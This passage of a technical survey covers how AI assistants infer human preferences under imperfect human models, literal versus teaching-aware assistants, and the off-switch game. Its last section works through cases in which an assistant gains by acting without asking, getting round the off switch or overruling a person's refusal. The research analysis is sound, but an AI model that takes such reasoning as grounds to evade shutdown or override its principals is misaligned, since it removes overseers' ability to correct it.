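The method in the last row predicted behaviour best, getting 72% of the optimal person's moves right in new grids, compared with 64% for the next best method. But it had learned almost nothing about what anyone wanted. Its score was the same for all 12 people, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with what they did. Starting from an optimal planner solved this problem because it steered the network away from modelling people as aiming for the worst outcome. Designers who want an assistant to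 learn someone's biases may therefore have to start by assuming that the person plans fairly well.

When the person planned perfectly, replacing an exact planning method with a learned neural network also reduced the assistant's reward from 98% of the possible total to about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

The full results are more mixed. The exact method obtained 87% to 99% for the five people who were biased but not noisy, but only 9% for the noisily rational person, and it averaged 72% across all 12. Mistaking noise for intention was much more harmful in these grids than overlooking a bias, probably because the assistant could do well just by finding the most valuable square, and most of the biased people still went there. The short-sighted person, who might never notice that square, had the lowest score of the five.

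### How much a small error matters

Even a good model of a person's biases will be slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. They measure the model's error by its divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero if the model predicts the probability of every choice correctly. If actions can vary continuously, then for any set of observations there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose wishes the assistant gets badly wrong.

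In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers low numbers, but is irrationally drawn to a tiny interval around one high number. If they pick that number, the assistant concludes that they like high numbers. The person would almost never pick a number in such a narrow interval, so the example is a poor guide to what usually happens.

Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If θ is the true setting of the reward function and θ̃ is the assistant's maximum-likelihood estimate, then on average

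‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D

Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The result assumes that exactly one setting fits the data best, and that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in θ. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves. Roughly, log-concavity means that as θ increases, an action's probability may rise and then fall, but may not fall and then rise again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues also describe a noisily rational person in a small grid who breaks this rule, because going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

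With unlimited data, only the assistant's model has to be log-concave, not the person's behaviour. The estimate θ̃ fits the person's choices at least as well as θ does, but by no more than D, so log-concavity keeps the two close. Because the condition concerns only the model, designers can check it before anyone uses the assistant, although they still won't know D.

Lowering β̂ doesn't necessarily strengthen the guarantee. For a noisily rational choice between two options whose rewards differ by at most 1, c is about 0.2 at β̂ = 1 but 0.01 at β̂ = 0.2, so the same divergence allows a squared error 20 times as large.

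In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about inferring rewards from demonstrations. They ask when an assistant with unlimited data is guaranteed to rank all possible behaviours in the same order as the person would. With the noisily rational model, this is guaranteed only if nothing but the value of β is wrong. If the assistant only has to identify the best behaviour, the model works for any person who, in every situation, takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. The short-sighted person on the lake does not meet this condition, because from most places they head for the wrong prize.

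That analysis counted any difference in ranking, however slight, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the error on a scale from 0, for identical rankings, to 1. They prove that if the assistant is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead to outcomes, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

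A small error in an assistant's model of a person's biases can lead it to infer rewards that favour the wrong option. Suppose a person chooses between a reward x today and a reward y tomorrow. The assistant assumes that people count tomorrow's rewards at 90% of their value, but this person counts them at 91%. Their behaviour reveals that the second option is worth 0.1 more to them than the first. The assistant concludes that 0.9y − x = 0.1, and one solution is x = −1,000 and y = −1,111. But at the person's actual 91%, this y would be worse than this x by about 11. If the assistant had already known that x was 0, it would have inferred that y was 0.111 instead of 0.110, a negligible error.

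The two groups disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how much the assistant knows in advance. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one setting of the reward function, which excludes cases like the one above. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems several reward functions fit the data equally well, and they want a guarantee that covers all of them. They accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid their negative results, as long as the true one is kept.

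Skalse and Abate also measure error differently from Hong and colleagues. Suppose someone with β = 1 prefers A to B by 0.01 and so chooses A 50.25% of the time. A model that is off by half a percentage point could make the assistant infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate would count this as the largest possible error because the ranking is reversed, while Hong and colleagues would record a squared error of 0.0004. The smaller figure better reflects what the person would lose in this choice, but it would be misleading if the assistant used only the ranking and later applied it to a decision with much higher stakes. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of this matters much if the aim is only to imitate the person, because the inferred rewards then don't have to match the person's real wishes.

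In Hong and colleagues' experiments on simple problems, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward, which supports their optimism about such problems. This held for simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping in a grid or cared too little about the future, and for others who misjudged their thrusters in the game Lunar Lander or were still learning to play it.

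Hong and colleagues then collected landing attempts from ten real people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the group and used it in place of a real person. As they shifted the assistant's model of the person from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the assistant's estimate of where the person wanted to land steadily improved.

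This is encouraging, but the models improved by moving straight towards the right answer, which designers can't count on. The assistant also had to infer only one number in each experiment, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. An assistant that already knows nearly everything about what a person wants can manage with a rough model of their biases, but one that has to learn many values at once may need a much better model.

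## Misjudging whether a person is teaching

A cook making dinner alone will wash their hands after touching raw chicken. If they are showing a beginner how to cook, they will also make sure the beginner sees them do it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) uses this example to distinguish doing a task from teaching it. An assistant that learns by watching has to make the same distinction, because an action can be much stronger evidence if the person chose it to inform.

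*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on grass. It watches a person walk to their destination. If the grass is forbidden, the person keeps to the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who is only trying to get there, is equally likely to take either route, while a *teaching* person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

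Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A *literal assistant*, which assumes that the person is literal, now puts the probability at 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 67%. A *pragmatic assistant*, which assumes that the person is teaching, becomes certain, because a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have used it.

If the person was literal and happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic assistant may now be certain of something false. The literal assistant's error, when the person was teaching, is to be only 67% sure of something it could have known for certain.

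Assuming that someone is teaching credits them with more strategic thought than assuming they are literal. A literal person needs to know only where they are going, while a teaching person also has to predict what the assistant will conclude from each route. An assistant therefore overestimates a literal person it mistakes for a teacher, and underestimates a teacher it mistakes for a literal person. Strategic thought is separate from the rationality level β, since a literal person may be flawless at getting where they want to go.

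### Three inequalities

Milli and Dragan prove that a literal assistant is safer in one specific sense. Let U(person, assistant) be the payoff that a person and an assistant get together. Then

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first and last inequalities hold by definition, because the pragmatic assistant is the one that does best with a teaching person and the literal assistant is the one that does best with a literal person. The middle one rests on the assumption that someone who tries to teach a literal assistant does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't try. The teaching can be imperfect, as long as it isn't counterproductive.

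The proof covers every game in which the person and the assistant share a payoff, whether that payoff is the reward they collect or the accuracy of the assistant's inference. Both assistants do worst with a literal person. By the last inequality, the literal assistant gets the higher payoff in that case, so it has the better worst-case payoff.

Milli and Dragan put more weight on another consequence, that a literal assistant with a teaching person does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with a literal person. They conclude that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is the worse mistake. But this comparison changes both the person and the assistant, so some of the difference may exist only because teachers are easier to work with. A designer can choose the assistant but usually has to accept whoever uses it. The relevant quantity for that choice is regret, which here means how much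 worse an assistant does than the one that suits the person. The three inequalities do not determine which assistant's regret is larger.

The grass example can go either way. Suppose the robot must now cross the park itself. A short cut over the grass gains 1 if the grass is allowed and loses 0.4 if it is forbidden, and the pavement gains 0. After seeing someone keep to the pavement, the literal assistant still gives a one-third chance that the grass is allowed. It expects to gain about 0.07 from the short cut, so it takes it. The pragmatic assistant stays on the pavement. If the grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are:

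| | Literal person | Teaching person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pragmatic assistant | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The literal assistant never averages less than 0.30, so it has the better worst case, as the proof requires. But the pragmatic assistant loses 0.05 by misjudging a literal person, while the literal assistant loses 0.20 by misjudging a teacher. The pragmatic assistant therefore does better on average when more than 20% of people teach.

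If the penalty for walking on forbidden grass is only 0.1, the literal assistant averages 0.45 with either person and the two regrets swap values. The pragmatic assistant is then the better choice only if more than 80% of people teach. To minimize the largest possible regret, a designer would choose the pragmatic assistant in the first case and the literal one in the second.

### What people do when they are told to teach

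Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave differently when teaching. In one experiment, about 60 people moved around a grid to one of three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal, and the other half had to show a partner where it was. Reaching the goal was enough to show this, but the second group still more often chose a path that ruled out the other goals early, on an average of 1.82 of three trials compared with 1.05 for the first group.

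The other experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants only earned points for themselves. Others also earned whatever a second person scored on a different grid after watching them. These teachers went out of their way to step on safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points on their own grids.

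Milli and Dragan reused these demonstrations, from 60 participants, to compare the two assistants. They modeled a teacher as wanting both to earn points and to raise a literal assistant's belief in the true reward function. Each assistant used the demonstrations to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with literal people than the literal assistant did with teachers. But the literal assistant also guessed slightly better than the pragmatic one when people had been told to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the pragmatic assistant had no advantage in the situation it was designed for. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic assistant did better, so the problem must be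 how real teachers depart from the model.

Some people told to teach don't do much teaching. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's accuracy barely changed.

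The researchers also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and literal behaviour from one step to the next. A 50/50 mixture fitted the teachers best, but mixing just 1% of one model into the other fitted far better than either model alone, probably because each model alone treats some ordinary human moves as almost impossible. The pragmatic assistant was still right 97% of the time when every simulated teacher used the 50/50 mixture, but only 90% of the time when each used the mixture that fitted one real participant. Differences between people therefore did more harm than the average departure from the teaching model.

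Even at 90%, the pragmatic assistant would have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan accept that the mixtures explain only part of the pragmatic assistant's poor performance with real people, and suspect that people differ from the model in other, unidentified ways. Giving the pragmatic assistant the better-fitting mixture as its human model didn't improve its guesses.

This last result seems odd, since a model that predicts people better ought to reveal more about what they want. Milli and Dragan use a small example to prove that it need not. Imagine nine people walking to one of two places, A or B, by one of three routes. Two models both predict that people going to A take the left route two thirds of the time and the middle one otherwise. They disagree about people going to B:

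| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people going to A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six people going to B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1: share of B-goers on each route | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2: share of B-goers on each route | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Model 1: chance that someone on this route is going to B | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Model 2: chance that someone on this route is going to B | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

Model 1 matches the routes perfectly and gives them four times the probability that model 2 does. But model 2 is the better guide to where people are going. Only the three people on the middle route are in doubt, and two of them are going to B. Model 1 gives the right destinations for all three a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%, and model 2 gives them 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 14.8%. (The printed proof has one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result.)

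Model 2 does better here because its error happens to offset a mistake in the assistant's prior, which starts with even odds although twice as many people are going to B. If the assistant knew how common each destination was, model 1 would score 14.8% and model 2 would score 12.8%. An exact human model with an exact prior is therefore still the best guide to these people's goals. In practice, however, models are never exact, and one can become much better at predicting behaviour by capturing habits that have nothing to do with what anyone wants.

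### A goal the person cannot get across

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend pragmatic assistants on different grounds. They argue that a literal assistant can be impossible to correct because it gives too little weight to a single action.

In their example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

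Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the assistant starts with a probability b that they do. They place a block at the side, which is the only useful move. Someone working alone on the tall shape could equally well have placed the next block at the side or on top. The literal assistant's probability for the wide shape therefore becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

At b = 1/2 this is 67%, as in the grass example, and at b = 1/3 it is exactly 50%. Below that, the assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person places their block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. The person has no move that leads to the wide shape.

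Assuming that the person is more rational does not help, because the formula already assumes they never make a mistake. The formula gives an upper limit on what the literal assistant can conclude from one move.

A pragmatic assistant has no such ceiling. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed their block on top, since that would have left a literal assistant in no doubt. It therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape, however unlikely that shape seemed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant corrigible because the person can redirect it with one move. Soares and colleagues use the word in a broader sense, whereas this assistant changes course only because it interprets the move as a signal under its model of the person.

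That model requires an extraordinarily rational person. If b is well below 1/3, a literal assistant will probably build the tall shape whatever the person does, so someone who wants the tall shape has little reason to signal it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get around this by assuming the person expects the literal assistant to make occasional mistakes. At b = 1%, with the assistant's rationality level set to 1 as in their plots, starting at the side leads to the wrong shape 12.8% of the time, compared with 11.9% for starting on top. The pragmatic assistant has to assume that the person will reliably act on this tiny difference.

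The table gives the probability of the wide shape after the person places a block at the side. The two middle columns compare the literal assistant's ceiling with the probability from a pragmatic assistant that assumes β̂ = 5. A person with that value would be fairly reliable in the coffee example.

| Before the move | Literal assistant's ceiling | Pragmatic assistant, β̂ = 5 | Pragmatic assistant, perfect rationality |
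|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% | 100% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 100% |
| 40% | 57% | 98% | 100% |

With β̂ = 5, the pragmatic assistant can still build the wrong shape for someone whose wish it thought unlikely. If it initially gave the wide shape a 1% probability, it would have to assume a β̂ of about 270 to end up favouring that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm avoids this problem by assuming the person is perfectly rational. The assistant therefore treats every block at the side as a request for the wide shape, however erratic the person is. They argue that this makes it more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate, which partly answers Milli and Dragan's worry. A person who knows how the assistant interprets each move can always get the shape they want.

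A person who doesn't know may be worse off. A literal person who wants the tall shape will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant will then build the wide one. Suppose 10% of people want the wide shape and both assistants use that figure. The literal assistant builds the wrong shape for that 10%, whether or not they are teaching. The pragmatic assistant builds the right shape for everyone who is teaching but the wrong one for 45% of literal people. If 25% of people want the wide shape, the literal assistant is wrong for 25% of people, and the pragmatic assistant is wrong for 37.5% of literal people. Misjudging a teacher then raises the error rate by 25 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for misjudging a literal person, although the literal assistant's worst error rate is still lower.

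The two kinds of failure also differ in whether people can learn to avoid them. The literal people could have got the tall shape by starting on top, and may well learn to do so after one or two failures. Those who want the wide shape from the literal assistant have no such workaround. The reply is therefore fairly persuasive for an assistant that someone uses every day, but much less so for one that strangers use once.

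It also applies only to what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call *action-separable* games, in which a person who is teaching has a distinct signal for every goal and can send it without a penalty. A game with three possible shapes and only two moves fails this condition, because at least two shapes would have to share a signal. The algorithm checks the condition first and reports when a game fails it, so a designer could fall back on a literal assistant in those cases.

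The ceiling is partly due to how short the game is. The person makes one move, can't remove a block and can't say what they want. In a longer task, each further move that was twice as likely from someone who wanted the wide shape would again double the odds that the person wanted it, and four such moves would raise the literal assistant's estimate from 10% to 64%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only by calculation on this one example, without human participants, so they do not show that people would discover the signals or use them.

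### When people can see the assistant's guesses

Several experiments have tested pragmatic assistants with real people, mostly in *programming by example*, where a person gives examples of what a program should do and the assistant works out the program. The pragmatic assistants did considerably better in these experiments than in Milli and Dragan's test.

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Pu, Ellis and colleagues asked 48 people to get a robot to reproduce a pattern on a seven-by-seven grid. The participants placed one symbol at a time and saw the robot's best guess after each. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with a pragmatic robot than with a literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier. They also needed fewer symbols with practice. Some reported that the pragmatic robot could work out the size of a pattern from its corners, whereas they had to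 mark the empty squares around it for the literal one.

Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, had 30 people communicate regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of text and not others. Half could give only strings that matched, and succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic assistant and 29 of 60 with the literal one. The other half could also give strings that did not match, and succeeded about 98% of the time with the pragmatic assistant and 97% with the literal one. Being able to show what they didn't mean, which the person in the block-building game cannot do, almost eliminated the difference in success, though the pragmatic assistant still needed fewer examples.

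The pragmatic approach also did better in two smaller studies of regular expressions. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) reports an advantage of 22.8 percentage points in a study with 11 people. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 94% with the pragmatic approach and 66% without it, in a study with eight people.

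These results don't refute Milli and Dragan, partly because the literal assistants in these studies were weaker than the ones Milli and Dragan used. Vaithilingam and colleagues explain the method with three cartoon faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. The speaker can say "none", "glasses" or "hat". If the speaker says "glasses", the literal assistant in these studies gives the two faces with glasses 50% each, because the word is true of both. The pragmatic assistant gives the face with only glasses 75%, because a helpful speaker who meant the other face would probably have said "hat".

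Milli and Dragan's literal assistant would be 67% sure, rather than 50%, that "glasses" means the face with only glasses. It would assume that the speaker picks a true word at random, so someone describing that face always says "glasses" and someone describing the other says it half the time. In this example, two thirds of the pragmatic assistant's advantage comes from considering what else the speaker could have said, which doesn't require the speaker to be teaching.

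The other important difference is that these participants saw the assistant's guess and could respond to it. If a pragmatic assistant reads too much into one example, the person can correct it with the next. The teachers in the coloured grid never saw what anyone had learned from them, so they couldn't correct a wrong conclusion. They were also teaching another person, and might have taught a robot differently. Nobody seems to have compared the two assistants with and without feedback on the same task, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement feedback explains.

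*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that treats a spoken or written instruction as part of a joint plan and infers the person's goal from both the instruction and their actions. It identified people's goals much more accurately than an assistant that used a language model to follow instructions literally. But it also used the person's actions, so the improvement isn't due only to assuming that people speak helpfully.

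The most recent human data suggest that people arrange things with an audience in mind. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual roles by having the better-informed party help someone else reach a known goal. Sixty participants had to place identical-looking keys on trays so that another player could tell which door each key opened. Given two equally convenient trays, one equally close to two doors and the other clearly nearer the right door, everyone chose the second. People's placements correlated at 0.954 with a model of a designer who tries to be informative, compared with 0.316 for a model of one who only tries to save the player walking.

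The results were less clear-cut for the 50 people who then had to interpret the placements. A literal model, based only on distance, already correlated with their judgements at 0.906, and a pragmatic model correlated at 0.949. These figures measure how well the models predict people's judgements, not whether those judgements were right. As the nine walkers show, a model that predicts behaviour better does not necessarily lead to better inferences from that behaviour. In one layout, some designers also chose the convenient tray over the informative ones, much like the participants who were told to teach but didn't.

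Designers can also try to improve the teaching instead of the assistant's interpretation of it. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler assistants that people find easier to teach. Ho and colleagues found that a standard literal algorithm learned the tile colours better from people who were teaching than from people who were only doing the task. A literal assistant can therefore benefit from good teaching without assuming that the person is teaching.

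But good teaching may need practice. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) trained beginners to demonstrate simple movements to a robot. The beginners' teaching improved by 79% on average, measured by how accurately the robot learned the skill, and by 64% for skills the training hadn't covered.

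## Letting a person switch the assistant off

Once an assistant has formed a view of what someone wants, it has to decide whether to act on that view or leave the decision to them. A low opinion of the person often made the assistant more cautious in its inferences, but it can also make the assistant more willing to act without deferring to them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this decision in the off-switch game, an assistance game in which the assistant has a plan that is worth U to the person. U may be positive or negative, and the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The payoff depends on which of three moves the assistant makes and on what the person would do:

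| Assistant's move | Person would allow the plan | Person would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Wait for the person's decision | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting without asking includes disabling the off switch or getting round the person in any other way.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. The assistant treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely to be what the booking is worth to the person, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant waits for the person to decide, a rational person will allow the booking only when its value is positive. That happens 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18.

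Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Even an assistant that is nearly sure of its plan does better by waiting, although it gains less. If the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, waiting is worth 40.5 on average and booking outright is worth 40.

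The assistant benefits from the off switch only because the person tends to press it when the plan is bad. Power cuts are as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the assistant gains nothing by staying exposed to them.

The incentive to wait disappears if the assistant is certain about the plan and has any doubt about the person. Suppose it is sure that booking the hotel is worth 10, and thinks the person turns down good plans one time in 20. Waiting is then worth only 9.5, so it books. If it had no doubts about the person, waiting and booking would be equally good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an assistant that knows a person's wishes exactly may lack a fact the person has, and so may go ahead with a plan the person knows to be disastrous.

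### Uncertainty about the plan and doubt about the person

For people who sometimes make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational model, so the probability that the person allows the plan is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × U))

They also assume that the assistant's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 then gives the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves:

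Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

A *correction* is a decision that overrules the assistant's best guess. The person either switches the assistant off when it would have acted, or allows a plan when it would have switched itself off. The term |μ| × P(correction) is the average loss corrections would cause if they came at random.

The other term offsets this loss, because people tend to stop bad plans more often than good ones. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow the plan if it gets slightly better, and E[π′(U)] is its average over the assistant's beliefs. If the person approves good and bad plans equally often, the slope is zero and waiting can't help. The slope matters more when σ is large, because a more uncertain assistant gains more from the person's judgement.

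The table gives Δ for a plan that the assistant expects to be worth 1:

| Person's rationality level | Fairly sure (σ = 1) | Unsure (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| β = 1 | −0.13 | +0.60 |
| β = 5 | +0.07 | +0.75 |
| Perfect | +0.08 | +0.76 |

When σ = 1, an assistant that mistakes a person with β = 5 for one with β = 1 will act without asking and lose 0.07 on average. The opposite mistake loses 0.13. When σ = 3, neither mistake changes what the assistant does, so with more uncertainty about the plan, designers can be somewhat wrong about the person without adding to the loss.

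Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to test whether an assistant should be made very uncertain about what a person wants. The assistant received a noisy observation of the person's preferences, and it was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched that evidence. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many possible actions, because it could no longer tell which one was worth proposing.

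### When the person is the better judge

A simpler version of the game makes it easier to compare the two errors. Let the plan be worth +v with probability p, which is at least one half, and −v otherwise. The person judges it correctly with probability q, whether it is good or bad. Acting is worth

p × v − (1 − p) × v = v(2p − 1)

If the assistant waits, the person allows a good plan with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth

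p × q × v − (1 − p) × (1 − q) × v = v(p + q − 1)

The difference is v(q − p), so the assistant should wait exactly when q is greater than p. In other words, it should defer if the person is more likely to be right about the plan than it is. Misjudging the person matters only if it puts them on the wrong side of p, and the loss is then v times the gap between q and p. With v = 2:

| Chance that the plan is good | Person's true accuracy | Assumed accuracy | Assistant's move | Average loss |
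|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 55% | Acts | 0.6 |
| 60% | 55% | 90% | Waits | 0.1 |
| 95% | 50% | 99% | Waits | 0.9 |

In the first row, the assistant underestimates a good judge and overrides them. This error is six times as bad as the reverse error in the second row. The third row is like the driverless car that lets a toddler switch it off. The car is very probably driving well and the toddler's decision is no better than a coin toss, so overestimating the toddler is a serious error.

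If nobody is worse than a coin toss, underestimating a person can lose at most v(1 − p), and overestimating them can lose at most v(p − 1/2). The two limits are equal at p = 75%. Underestimating can lose more when p is below 75% and the assistant has good reason to be unsure, while overestimating can lose more when p is above 75% and the assistant has good reason to be confident.

A low estimate of someone's reliability therefore has two opposing effects, which sometimes cancel out. Suppose v = 1, and an assistant starts with even odds on the plan and learns about it only from the person's own noisily rational choices. After one choice in favour of the plan, p and q are both 73% if the assistant assumes β = 1, and both 99.3% if it assumes β = 5. After a second, p exceeds q on either assumption. Misjudging β doesn't affect whether this assistant defers, because it discounts the person's past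 choices and their next decision equally.

The effects don't cancel if the assistant's confidence comes from somewhere else, such as a manufacturer's assumptions about its customers. If those assumptions put p at 80% before the person has done anything, an assistant that assumes β = 1 will override the person, and one that assumes β = 5 will wait.

The examples so far also assume that p is correct. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of plans that are good only 60% of the time, and correctly estimates that the person is right 90% of the time. It will act without asking, and with v = 2 it loses 0.6 on average. If it had overestimated the person at 97%, it would have waited and lost nothing. Overestimating a person can therefore protect them from an assistant's overconfidence in its own plans.

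An overconfident assistant can also underestimate the person. When the person in this example refuses a plan, the assistant calculates a 68% chance that the refusal was a mistake, but the true chance is 14%. If the assistant learns how reliable people are from how often they seem to be wrong, it will rate them as less reliable for correcting it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that engineers must commit to treating human interventions as informative, because an assistant cannot learn this from behaviour alone.

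### Unequal stakes and unequal mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove the assumptions of a normal distribution and noisy rationality. They allow the assistant to have any beliefs about the plan and the person to make any pattern of mistakes, and show that five numbers settle what the assistant should do:

- the probability p that the plan is good
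- the average gain G if it is good
- the average loss L if it is bad
- the probability a that the person allows a good plan
- the probability b that the person stops a bad one

Waiting is better than acting when

(1 − p) × b × L > p × (1 − a) × G

The left side is the average loss the person prevents by stopping bad plans, and the right side is the average gain they give up by stopping good ones.

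Keeping a and b separate matters because a single accuracy score can be misleading. If 95% of plans are good, a person who always clicks "allow" is right 95% of the time, but the assistant gains nothing by asking them. An assistant that judged this person by their overall accuracy would greatly overestimate their value as a safeguard.

If the person is equally accurate about good and bad plans, and acting is at least as good as switching off, the condition becomes

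q > p × G / (p × G + (1 − p) × L)

With equal stakes this is the rule that q must exceed p, but unequal stakes can move the threshold a long way:

| Chance that the plan is good | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Accuracy needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 2 | 95% |
| 95% | 1 | 10 | 66% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 98.8% |

In the middle row, a bad plan does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. Even an assistant that is rightly 95% sure of its plan should then ask someone who is right only 70% of the time. On average, it loses 0.355 if it underestimates someone who is right 90% of the time and so doesn't ask, compared with 0.225 if it defers to a toddler who is right half the time. The case for thinking highly of people's judgment is therefore strongest when a plan will probably go well but could go very badly.

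The bottom row shows the hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90. Neth shows that if the person gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better on average by booking without asking. Such mistakes can arise even when the person is rational, because the assistant might mishear them or suspect them of lying about what they want.

Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. An assistant that defers has to do what the person decides, while one that is only learning can hear the answer and still choose for itself. By the assistant's own estimate, learning is never worse than acting at once, provided that asking has no downside, it updates its beliefs correctly and it maximizes expected value. But it can still overrule the person. If they give the wrong answer 2% of the time, a refusal leaves the assistant 84% sure that they don't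 want the hotel. It still books the room, because the person would gain much more from a good stay than they would lose from a bad one.

Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for an assistant to ignore unreliable people if it started with reasonable beliefs. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want. If deference depends on the assistant's starting beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

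Designers could try to restore deference by having the assistant assume that people never err. Neth doubts that this would work, because such an assistant would be bad at many practical tasks, and a wrong model of people can itself cause failures of deference. The first objection seems less serious if the assistant makes this assumption only when deciding whether to obey, and uses a realistic model for everything else. But it would still obey the toddler in the car, because it would assume that the toddler never errs.

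### What the assistant knows and the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant with information the person lacks may do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In one of their examples, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's unwanted files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0:

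| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 will refuse, because the code is worth −1 to them on average, and a person with version 2.0 will allow it. The overall average payoff is then 1. The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern, which raises the overall average to 1.75. It is reasonable for a person with version 1.0 to refuse legacy code, because they can't distinguish it from modern code that would crash the computer.

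The result would be better still if the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had. They could then allow the code in exactly the two cases where it helps, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could leave every decision to them. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, always waiting is an optimal strategy if the assistant can report everything it has observed, and that the assistant never needs to wait if the person can report everything they have observed.

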